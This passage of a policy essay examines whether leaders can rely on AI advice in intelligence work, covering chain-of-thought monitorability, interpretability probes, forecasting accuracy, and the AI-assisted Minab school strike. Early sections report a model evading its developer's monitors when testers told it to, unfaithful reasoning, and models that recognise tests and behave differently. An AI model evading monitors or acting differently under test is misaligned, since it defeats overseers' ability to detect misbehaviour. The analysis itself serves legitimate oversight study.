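That reassurance is weakening. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that misbehaviour had become harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning. It also said that Astra could do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. OpenAI's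 disclosure drew heavy criticism, but Davies and Bearman point out that the company released the model anyway.

OpenAI also found that Astra could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers told it to. The company saw no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and Astra was less likely overall to break safety and security rules than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For an intelligence agency, a model that ordinarily behaves well is therefore less of a risk than the evasion finding might suggest. But if someone has tampered with the model or its instructions, its chain of thought is weak evidence that it is behaving well.

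Some of this text is also hard to read, because models drift from standard English into their own shorthand. When OpenAI published the reasoning of some misbehaving AI agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original. The reader depends on a translator, as an intelligence officer does with intercepted messages in a foreign language, but here the translator has no native speakers to consult.

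Inspecting an AI's reasoning also requires access to it, and developers hesitate to release raw chains of thought because competitors could train on them and because the chains sometimes contain dangerous information. Developers have made exceptions. For example, several companies let METR, a non-profit evaluator, read their models' raw reasoning under agreed terms. Davies and Bearman want governments and other qualified outsiders to have such access routinely, along with relevant details of how the models are built.

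### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to try to avoid relying on its own explanations. Li and colleagues tried this on a DeepSeek model that had analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's activity whether its reasoning included a step such as identifying a flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

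Classifiers that saw only the written text did about as well as the probes. The researchers recorded the model's activity while it was rereading its own reasoning, so the probes may have been picking up the words on the page. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with identifying a flaw, the model changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed randomly chosen patterns. This is modest evidence that the pattern helped produce the verdict.

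The researchers also tested whether a reader could use the written reasoning to catch mistakes. A panel of three OpenAI models saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and the correct solution, and had to judge whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The panel agreed with the human verdict on 42 per cent of the DeepSeek model's analyses, less than the 53 per cent it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Across the work of three models, it identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case it accepted a detailed explanation of a memory error that could not have happened, which a human expert rejected. The panel's models were older, and newer ones might do better. Even so, the case of the Army's rocket analysts in 2002 had shown that people whose job is to assess a technical argument can miss its flaws even when it is open to inspection.

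Li and colleagues showed that a hint from an authority changed a model's answer to a factual question, but they could not show how. They tried seven methods, and none isolated a compact mechanism. They stress that one may still exist, or that the computation may be spread too widely for such methods to find.

An analyst's brain is not much easier to inspect than an AI model. Researchers can, however, run any number of experiments on a model. A successful method could eventually make AI the easier of the two to inspect, but a leader who needs an assessment this week cannot rely on that.

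### Can AI output meet Directive 203?

Directive 203 requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and to consider alternatives. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a government intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, asked what an AI tool would have to do to satisfy the directive, concentrating on these two requirements.

McMahon's main example is a surveillance report on a suspected spy who drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that summarised this as driving "evasively" would have presented a judgment as a fact. To meet the standard, it would need to cite the report, quote it exactly, and say separately that such driving may be an attempt to shake off surveillance, with a source for that claim. If a later report showed that somebody else had been driving, the tool would have to revise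 its conclusion. It would also have to offer a plausible alternative and explain why the alternative is weaker.

A human checker can verify citations and quotations by opening the cited report, without knowing what happened inside the model. A well-built tool might provide them more consistently than a tired analyst. Assumptions are harder to check. A model can easily list them, but the hint experiments give reason to doubt that the list will include everything that influenced the answer.

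Analysts can't guarantee a complete list of what shaped their judgments either, as mirror-imaging showed. With a model, a checker can at least change the input, by saying that the driver was someone else or by removing a report, and see whether the judgment changes. If it stays the same without a report, that report was probably not supporting it, even if the model cited it. Removing a report doesn't work with an analyst who has already read it, because the analyst can't forget it and start again.

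At the time, the directive did not explicitly mention technology, though McMahon thought its rule about describing methods might cover AI. He proposed adding that analysts who use generative AI must rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. He also wanted AI tools to follow the principles of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency. One of these is that a system's explanations should correctly reflect how it produced its output, and the research on chains of thought suggests this is the hardest of his conditions to meet. In 2026 the CIA's analysts were still working out how to check and cite AI's contributions.

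### When the analyst and the AI wrote it together

McMahon's amendment depends on analysts being able to tell their own judgment from the tool's. He had doubts about this himself, citing studies in which some office workers let AI replace their judgment and their work got worse. The June 2026 CIA journal article that warned analysts about authoritative-sounding AI text goes further and describes generative AI as a co-author of analysis. It argues that AI affects an assessment before anyone reaches a conclusion, by shaping how the analyst frames the problem and which possibilities come to mind.

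Suppose an analyst asks a model what could explain a convoy of lorries at a foreign missile base. The model suggests four explanations. The analyst spends a week on them, rules out three with good evidence, and signs an assessment in favour of the fourth. The analyst did every step after the list and can defend each one. The assessment considers alternatives, as Directive 203 requires. But the true explanation was a fifth that the model didn't mention. If an investigator later asks why nobody considered it, the analyst's honest answer won't explain the omission, because the analyst never noticed that anything was missing.

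The Iraq estimate had a similar gap. Nobody had explored the possibility that Saddam had destroyed his weapons, but investigators could at least ask officials why. In the lorry case, the analyst does not know why the explanation was missing, and any reason the model gives may be another plausible invention.

In the policy-rating experiment that Peters describes, people who defended a position that was not originally theirs tended to keep it. This suggests that the problem could grow as the assessment moves through the agency. An analyst who adopts a model's suggestion and then argues for it in front of rival agencies may come to hold it as firmly as any other belief. The commitment that makes human reasons more dependable would then reinforce the model's idea. This is only a plausible extension of the finding, because opinions about policy are not intelligence judgments.

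AI may also weaken analysts' training. Peters argues that an expert's intuition deserves some trust even when the expert can't explain it, because it grew out of years of explicit reasoning and correction by others. The CIA journal article raises the concern that junior analysts who work with AI will have less of the back-and-forth with mentors that teaches them to think analytically. Their intuitions would then deserve less trust.

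The article recommends that agencies mark what AI contributed to each product, describe the prompts analysts used, and keep logs. With such a log, an investigator could ask the model about the lorries again, in several wordings, and see whether the fifth explanation appears. Analysts could also write down their own explanations before consulting the model, which would show what it added and what it only confirmed. Both steps take little effort, but they have to happen at the time, because an analyst questioned a year later may sincerely remember thinking of everything alone.

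## Can tests and track records replace inspection?

A president does not need to know how an adviser reached an answer if someone can check whether the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) applies this idea to AI advice and argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld think it matters much less, for a single decision, whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer.

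### When an explanation helps

In their main example, an AI system says that a path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. A person who gets only that answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall, without knowing how the system found it.

Most AI explanations don't work like this. A system that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable may highlight the words that most influenced the result. Those words may sound favourable even when the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

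Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental results on people making decisions with AI advice, looking for cases where person and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations clearly produced this improvement in five cases, and in all five they helped people verify the answer. In 21 cases the explanations didn't allow verification, and the combination did no better than the better of the two alone. In the other three the combination did better, but it also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The split is very neat, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. Some of the experiments also found that people trusted advice more when it came with an explanation, even a poor one.

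Newer work mostly supports them. The panel that Li and colleagues tested missed most of the wrong analyses despite seeing the reasoning. This evidence is indirect because the panel consisted of AI models. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, a paper on opaque military systems, Wood (2026) thinks explanations could help people who already know a system well but also give them a false sense of security. Wood says only research on real teams can settle this.

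Someone else could check the missile length that Lundahl cited to Kennedy, just as they could check the path drawn through the maze. The claim that Khrushchev would not dare to send missiles to Cuba was more like the highlighted film review, because a reader could find the reasons convincing without being able to check the conclusion.

Reviewers can still grade the reasoning, but not very consistently. In *Better Together*, 15 people used criteria from Directive 203 to rate 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. Individual ratings were unreliable despite training, and the researchers recommended at least three raters for each report.

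### Testing a warning of invasion

Suppose an AI system reads 60 secret reports and tells a president that there is a 70 per cent chance that one country will invade its neighbour within a month. Nobody can verify the forecast in time, but a specialist can experiment on the system in ways that would be impossible with a human analyst.

The specialist could start by asking the system the same question 200 times. If the answers range from 30 to 90 per cent, the president should give little weight to having been told 70. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecast that Scott Alexander bought from a commercial AI system for $8 in July 2026, which took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At that price, 200 runs would cost $1,600. But consistent answers would not prove the forecast right, because a system that shared the assumptions of the 2002 Iraq estimate could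 give the same wrong answer every time.

Next, the specialist could change one fact. For example, the specialist could replace a report that the army has moved blood supplies to the border with one that the blood is still in its depots. The forecast probability of an invasion should then fall. Adding a note that the president expects an invasion should not change it. Models may well fail such tests. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites earlier research in which models typically revised their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when given new evidence.

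The specialist could also remove a source. If the forecast drops to 35 per cent without a certain defector, the president knows whom to have questioned again. The specialist has to remove everything that came from the defector together, which requires a record of which reports share an origin. Deleting just one of Curveball's reports, for example, would probably have changed nothing. The test can also mislead when two sources are each enough to support the warning, because removing either one leaves the forecast unchanged.

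These experiments show what the forecast depends on, but not whether 70 per cent is the right number. To find that out, the specialist could give the system the reports that were available before past invasions and false alarms, and count how often it was right. But the model's training data probably includes how those cases ended. According to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, telling a model to disregard the outcome does not reliably make it answer as if it didn't know it. Changing the names may not help much either, because an army preparing to cross a canal in 1973 is easy to recognise.

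More recent cases avoid the problem only if the system cannot look up the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a replay in which an AI forecaster scored slightly better than the superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The AI's developers acknowledged that 1.65 per cent of the search results had leaked later information. Even that small share might account for such a narrow lead.

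A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Specialists can make this less likely by mixing test questions into ordinary work, or avoid it by scoring the system on real questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Either way, the results apply only to the tested version. If the developer replaces the model, the agency must repeat the tests or keep using the old version.

All this requires good records. The practitioners writing in The Cipher Brief want agencies to store each judgment as the analyst made it, with its sources and the weight given to each, and never revise it. If a judgment proves wrong, a reviewer can look for the step that failed. They do not claim that this makes analysts more accurate, and they do not yet have a long track record. They use the method to record human judgments because they do not trust a model's account of its own reasoning. But a log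 of a model's use can still preserve the exact question, the reports supplied, the model version and the answer, so that a specialist can repeat the experiment.

### How often human analysts are right

The continuity argument assumes that leaders can judge experts by their results. But Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, write that most intelligence agencies do not know how accurate their forecasts are because they do not track it.

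The best evidence comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability, such as a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division then worked out what had happened.

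The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which takes account of how sure the analysts were. Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An analyst who says 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074, compared with the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent.

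The forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. Their main fault was caution, and Mandel and Barnes found that making the probabilities more extreme, for instance by treating 75 per cent as 90, cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. However, they fitted this correction to the same forecasts, and they warned other agencies not to copy it without first studying their own forecasts.

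Easy questions do not seem to explain the good results. In a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the researchers converted phrases such as "likely" into numbers for another 2,013 forecasts. They found similar accuracy and caution, and the key judgments were as accurate as the rest. The evidence on American intelligence is more limited. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* covers ten public documents, including the key judgments of two declassified National Intelligence Estimates, and finds their forecasts reasonably well calibrated.

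Analysts can do this well on average even though the missile gap and Iraq estimates were so wrong. Those estimates are famous because they were wrong, so they tell us little about the average. Mandel and Barnes also scored only forecasts, so a statement about the present, such as "Iraq has biological weapons", would not have counted. They left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because vague wording or mixed outcomes made it unclear whether they had come true. Including these would have worsened the average score only to 0.090.

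The government left the numerical probabilities out of the finished reports, so the officials who read them could not have scored the forecasts this way.

### How AI forecasters compare

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuing test of AI forecasters. On the questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast for the first time.

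The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a human score fixed in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time.

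A more serious problem for intelligence work is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on market questions, while a president asking about a secret weapons programme has no such price to start from. The market price is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten it after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the superforecasters' median had not either.

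The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the frozen comparison by having professionals and AI systems, or bots, answer new questions in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best bots has done against a team of professionals:

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals (0 = equal) |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
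| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to rule out chance, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In a separate Metaculus contest, an AI won the seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the scores support the change of mind.

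The table also shows how quickly a track record can go out of date. Anyone who judged AI forecasters by their mid-2025 results would have badly underestimated the systems available a year later.

The Canadian analysts' score of 0.074 is not directly comparable with the 0.108 that one AI forecaster scored in the replay of ForecastBench questions. Superforecasters scored 0.111 on the same questions as the AI, which suggests that these were harder than the ones the Canadians faced. A fair comparison would require the analysts and the AI to answer the same questions with the same secret reports.

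Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Presidents often ask conditional questions. In October 1962 Kennedy needed to know what Moscow would do if he ordered a blockade or if he bombed the missile sites, but he could see the outcome of only the option he chose. Mandel and Barnes also left conditional forecasts out of their scores, so analysts' good results do not show how well they answer such questions.

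### How long a track record takes

Suppose a president's analysts are right 80 per cent of the time and a new AI adviser may be right 90 per cent of the time. That would halve the number of mistakes. To tell the difference, a checker would need about 83 resolved judgments on comparable questions:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 83

The figure 1.645 limits an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time to a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, and 0.842 gives one who is right 90 per cent of the time an 80 per cent chance. The AI would have to get at least 73 of the 83 right to pass. If the checker must also estimate the analysts' accuracy from separate questions, the test needs about 157 judgments from each adviser.

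The president would learn very little from ten judgments. The weaker adviser has a 38 per cent chance of getting at least nine right, compared with 74 per cent for the stronger one. If the president initially thinks the AI is equally likely to be either, and it gets exactly nine right, the probability that it is the stronger one rises only to 59 per cent.

Collecting 83 comparable crises at two a year would take more than 40 years. Accuracy is even harder to judge when the event is rare. If an attack comes once in 200 months, an adviser who says every month that there will be no attack is right 99.5 per cent of the time but never warns of one. A checker therefore has to count missed attacks and false alarms separately, and may have only a handful of attacks to count.

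An agency can collect results faster by asking smaller questions, such as whether an army will move fuel to an airfield by Friday. But even dozens of results may be too few to judge a forecaster. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live trial of an AI on 64 market questions, which its developers said was too small to distinguish the AI from the market consensus. And someone who predicts fuel deliveries well may not be good at predicting wars.

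Fok and Weld point out another limit. If the record shows that the AI is usually more accurate than the analysts, a president who always follows it will do better on average than one who always follows them. But that president will be only as accurate as the AI. To do better, the president or a delegate has to recognise when the AI is wrong.

### Why surprise attacks are different

Brenner argues that AI will not end strategic surprise, because a better machine cannot remove the obstacles to predicting it. Some concern information, which is hard to collect on closed countries such as North Korea, and AI makes false information easier to produce. Others concern the people who receive the warnings. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. In 1941 senior American officers refused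 to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable.

Brenner's strongest point is that opponents react. A government that expects an attack may move its troops, and the attacker may then change the plan, whereas carrying an umbrella does not stop the rain. Brenner also cites Handel's paradox, that a very risky attack seems unlikely, so the victim doesn't prepare, which makes the attack less risky. An adviser who has learned from history that governments seldom take such risks will be least prepared when one does.

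Brenner goes too far in calling the future "not amenable to probabilistic quantification". The Canadian analysts put probabilities on political events for years, and their forecasts were largely accurate. Brenner's argument is more convincing for rare, deliberate surprises, where there are few past cases and someone is trying to mislead the forecaster. Human advisers face the same difficulty, as Israel's did in 1973, so this gives a president no reason to prefer them to a machine.

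The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, think trained people are already close to the limit of how well geopolitics can be predicted, and they expect AI not to do meaningfully better. Bots have caught up with the professionals on Metaculus without clearly passing them, which is consistent with this view. But two close seasons are not enough to show that such a limit exists.

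Repeatable tests also help opponents. A government that obtained the same model could describe its invasion plans to it, alter the visible preparations, and ask again until the predicted chance of an attack fell. The Soviet Union could not test its plans on Sherman Kent's CIA analysts this way.

### Learning to handle an opaque system

People can learn when to overrule a machine without seeing inside it. Fok and Weld mention photographers who rely on a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, because they know it is unreliable there. Wood bases trust in military AI on this kind of knowledge, arguing that soldiers should treat an opaque system roughly as a handler treats a dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind but has trained with it, knows what makes it misbehave, and decides when to let it off the leash.

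Under this proposal, future handlers would take part in training the system. They would learn what data it was trained on, watch it make mistakes, and try to trick or break it. After each deployment, they would help technicians find out what went wrong. Like Zerilli and colleagues, Wood points out that people trust one another without being able to read minds.

For the invasion warning, the handler would be an intelligence officer acting for the president, so the check would be delegated. After a year of testing the system with forged reports and old false alarms, the officer might know that it overreacts to troop movements in the autumn, when the army in question always holds exercises. This knowledge would help the president more than an overall accuracy figure, because it bears directly on the warning.

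Learning to handle a forecasting system well is harder than learning to handle a dog. A dog handler sees within seconds whether the dog has obeyed. An intelligence officer may wait months for an outcome, and if the system warns of an invasion, the president sends troops and no invasion follows, the officer can't tell whether the warning was wrong or the troops deterred the attack. Wood also acknowledges that familiarity doesn't automatically make behaviour predictable, even for pet owners. An agency would therefore have to score its handlers as well as the system, by recording when they advised overruling it and whether they were right.

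An update could also make the officer's experience with a model misleading, because the new version may behave differently. Wood wants handlers to have a say in retraining, but this helps only if the agency controls when its model changes.

Wood accepts that even an experienced handler cannot be sure how a system will behave in a situation that is new to it, and a serious crisis is likely to be new. An honest handler could at least tell the president that nothing in the tests had resembled the crisis.

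## Do speed and volume leave leaders time to check?

An intelligence officer who has spent a year learning where a warning system goes wrong still needs time to use that knowledge when a warning arrives. According to the novelty argument, AI takes this time away by producing more judgments than people can review and by helping opponents act sooner, which makes waiting for a review more dangerous.

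### How volume and speed squeeze a review

The average time available to check each judgment is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours each one works, divided by the number of judgments. With 12-hour shifts, it falls quickly:

| Judgments a day | Ten reviewers | One reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12 hours | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 100 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |

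An agency could hire more reviewers, but one attraction of AI is that it needs fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a US Army corps that used AI to select targets with 20 people. It performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. If the two handled similar numbers of targets, each target received about a hundredth of the human labour. Much of the lost labour was probably fetching and copying data, but someone who assembles a file by hand may notice something odd in it.

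Reviewers could check a random sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 judgments are wrong and reviewers have time to check 50. They have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Sampling helps an agency estimate how often a system is wrong, but it will miss most of the mistakes. Reviewers could instead check the judgments that matter most, but these may be hard to identify, because a school wrongly listed as a barracks looks like any other barracks on the list.

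The faster an opponent can act, the more harm a government risks by taking time to check a warning. Suppose one warning in ten is false, acting on a false warning would do 100 units of harm, and an hour of checking catches half of the false ones. Checking then prevents 5 units of harm on average (0.1 × 0.5 × 100), so it is worthwhile if an hour's delay does less harm than that. If the opponent starts using AI to plan and strike faster, the delay might do 8 units of harm. The government then has a reason to act on the warning unchecked, even though it is no more reliable than before, and the opponent can do the same calculation.

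Military leaders present this speed as an advantage. Two weeks into the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said AI tools helped American leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

### Maven and the first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data from many sources and uses machine learning to help identify targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on it to find the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Planners click, drag and drop within a single program, which condenses hours or days of work into minutes, according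 to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, by O'Connor's count. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and about 430 a day over the month.

These figures do not show that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds, because planners can prepare a target list before a war begins. Similar claims about other wars have proved doubtful. Early reports said that Israeli officers in Gaza had only seconds to approve targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had decided to accept.

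Accounts also differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The difference matters because an officer who receives a finished list has less reason to check the evidence than one who has to build the list from points of interest.

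### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor says it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults.

The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong. Just Security describes video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base next door on the same day, and missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. By mid-March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026). In September the military had still not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly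 Iran School Strike* (2026).

The school was also not hard to identify. It stood less than 100 yards from a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separated them by 2016. The school had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

The rest comes mostly from unnamed officials. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg as reporting that American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that at least some analysts had noticed the changes but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan,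 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, adds from Bloomberg that one analyst recorded the changes in 2019 in a system not connected to that database.

A reviewer could have found the mistake in minutes by looking for the school's website or comparing an old satellite image with a new one. Military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison. Two Israeli officials told the Washington Post that the Americans had not cross-checked the target with Israel's military beforehand (carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

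The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. At the first day's volume, ten people on 12-hour shifts could have given each target seven minutes, which might have been enough to find the website, while one person could have given each only 43 seconds. By Erfan's account, no civilian-harm official looked at the Minab site. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

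### How much of the blame belongs to AI

Early accounts of the Minab strike mostly cleared the technology. Officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably an ordinary human error, and Semafor's sources also blamed people. A later Bloomberg investigation listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and hurried targeting. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but we can't infer from this how long that person looked at the evidence.

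Two reports about warnings are hard to reconcile. According to Erfan's summary, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts. Both reports could be true if the alerts appeared in one system while the staff relied on another.

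According to CNN's sources, officers had the warnings and chose speed. Bloomberg's sources say some staff stopped looking because they thought a machine was doing it for them. If that is right, it would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should prompt doubt.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its product had caused the strike. It later gave Maven new features for re-examining the intelligence behind a target and flagging inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. The new features show that software could have done this check, though not that Palantir was at fault.

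As of 26 November, when O'Connor wrote, the Pentagon had not published its findings, which would help to settle these disputes. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent blamed the delay that followed on the need to examine failures going back years. Members of Congress demanded the findings' release in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

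The published accounts attribute the fault at Minab to an out-of-date database entry, which anyone with access could have checked in a few minutes. None attributes it to the opacity of a neural network. Minab is therefore weak evidence that leaders need to see inside AI systems, though it is better evidence that people under pressure to produce targets skip easy checks.

Even that lesson predates AI. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls an American strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, and another that killed 10 civilians in 2021 after the targets were misidentified.

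### From targets to the decision to go to war

A president deciding whether to start a war can usually spend an evening on a single estimate. A targeting cell may make a thousand similar judgments in a day, but the president makes this decision only once, and AI does not increase that number. The review times in the table therefore do not apply to the president's decision.

The time pressure falls on the people who check intelligence for the president, rather than on the president. An estimate of another country's intentions can depend on hundreds of smaller judgments, such as whose voice is on a recording, what a convoy is carrying or which intercepts an analyst should read. These are similar in number and kind to the judgments made in targeting. If nobody has time to check them, an error in one can reach the president as an established fact, as Curveball's false claim about mobile weapons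 factories did in 2002.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that AI already affects decisions to go to war indirectly, through its use in collecting and analysing intelligence. They think researchers have focused too much on AI "on the battlefield" and too little on AI "in the war-room". They also describe two ways AI could affect these decisions more directly. A government could give an automated defence system the power to respond to an attack, so that a machine in effect started the war. Or an AI system could advise leaders on whether to fight, leaving the decision to them.

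Erskine and Miller call more direct contributions by existing AI systems "imminent and inevitable". Their evidence for indirect influence is much better, since American agencies already use AI in this way. Their evidence for direct contributions consists of reported trials of systems that predict attacks, agreements between AI companies and the military, and governments' fear of falling behind. This makes it likely that leaders will receive such advice, but doesn't show that they will inevitably follow it.

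They also worry that leaders will defer more readily to fluent language models because the models seem to reason and seek the truth. In their view, the models do neither and only predict the next symbol. That description understates what current systems can do, since some forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. But leaders could also defer too much to an accurate system, because a long run of correct answers gives them reason to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

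Minab is also a poor guide to strategic decisions because someone could look up whether a building was a school, but not how Iran would respond to months of bombing. In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war continued. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Even with a perfect list of targets, the president would not have known whether destroying them would end the war.

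Second, much of the hurry on 28 February was self-imposed, because the United States and Israel chose when to attack. Hitting many targets before Iran could react had military advantages, but Iranian speed did not force planners to include a site they had not re-checked. Leaders have much less choice when they learn that missiles may be heading towards them.

The false report about the Chinese ship is closer to the judgments a president faces, because it was about what another power was doing.

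### How officers and officials treat AI advice

Kahn and colleagues tested automation bias on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether its advice was right. The main results come from the five easier rounds out of ten, in which participants could work out the correct answer from what they saw.

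| Result | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to make a mistake by following the AI. Members of the public scored close to chance in practice, which gave many of them good reason to take advice. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. They suspect military training explains the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

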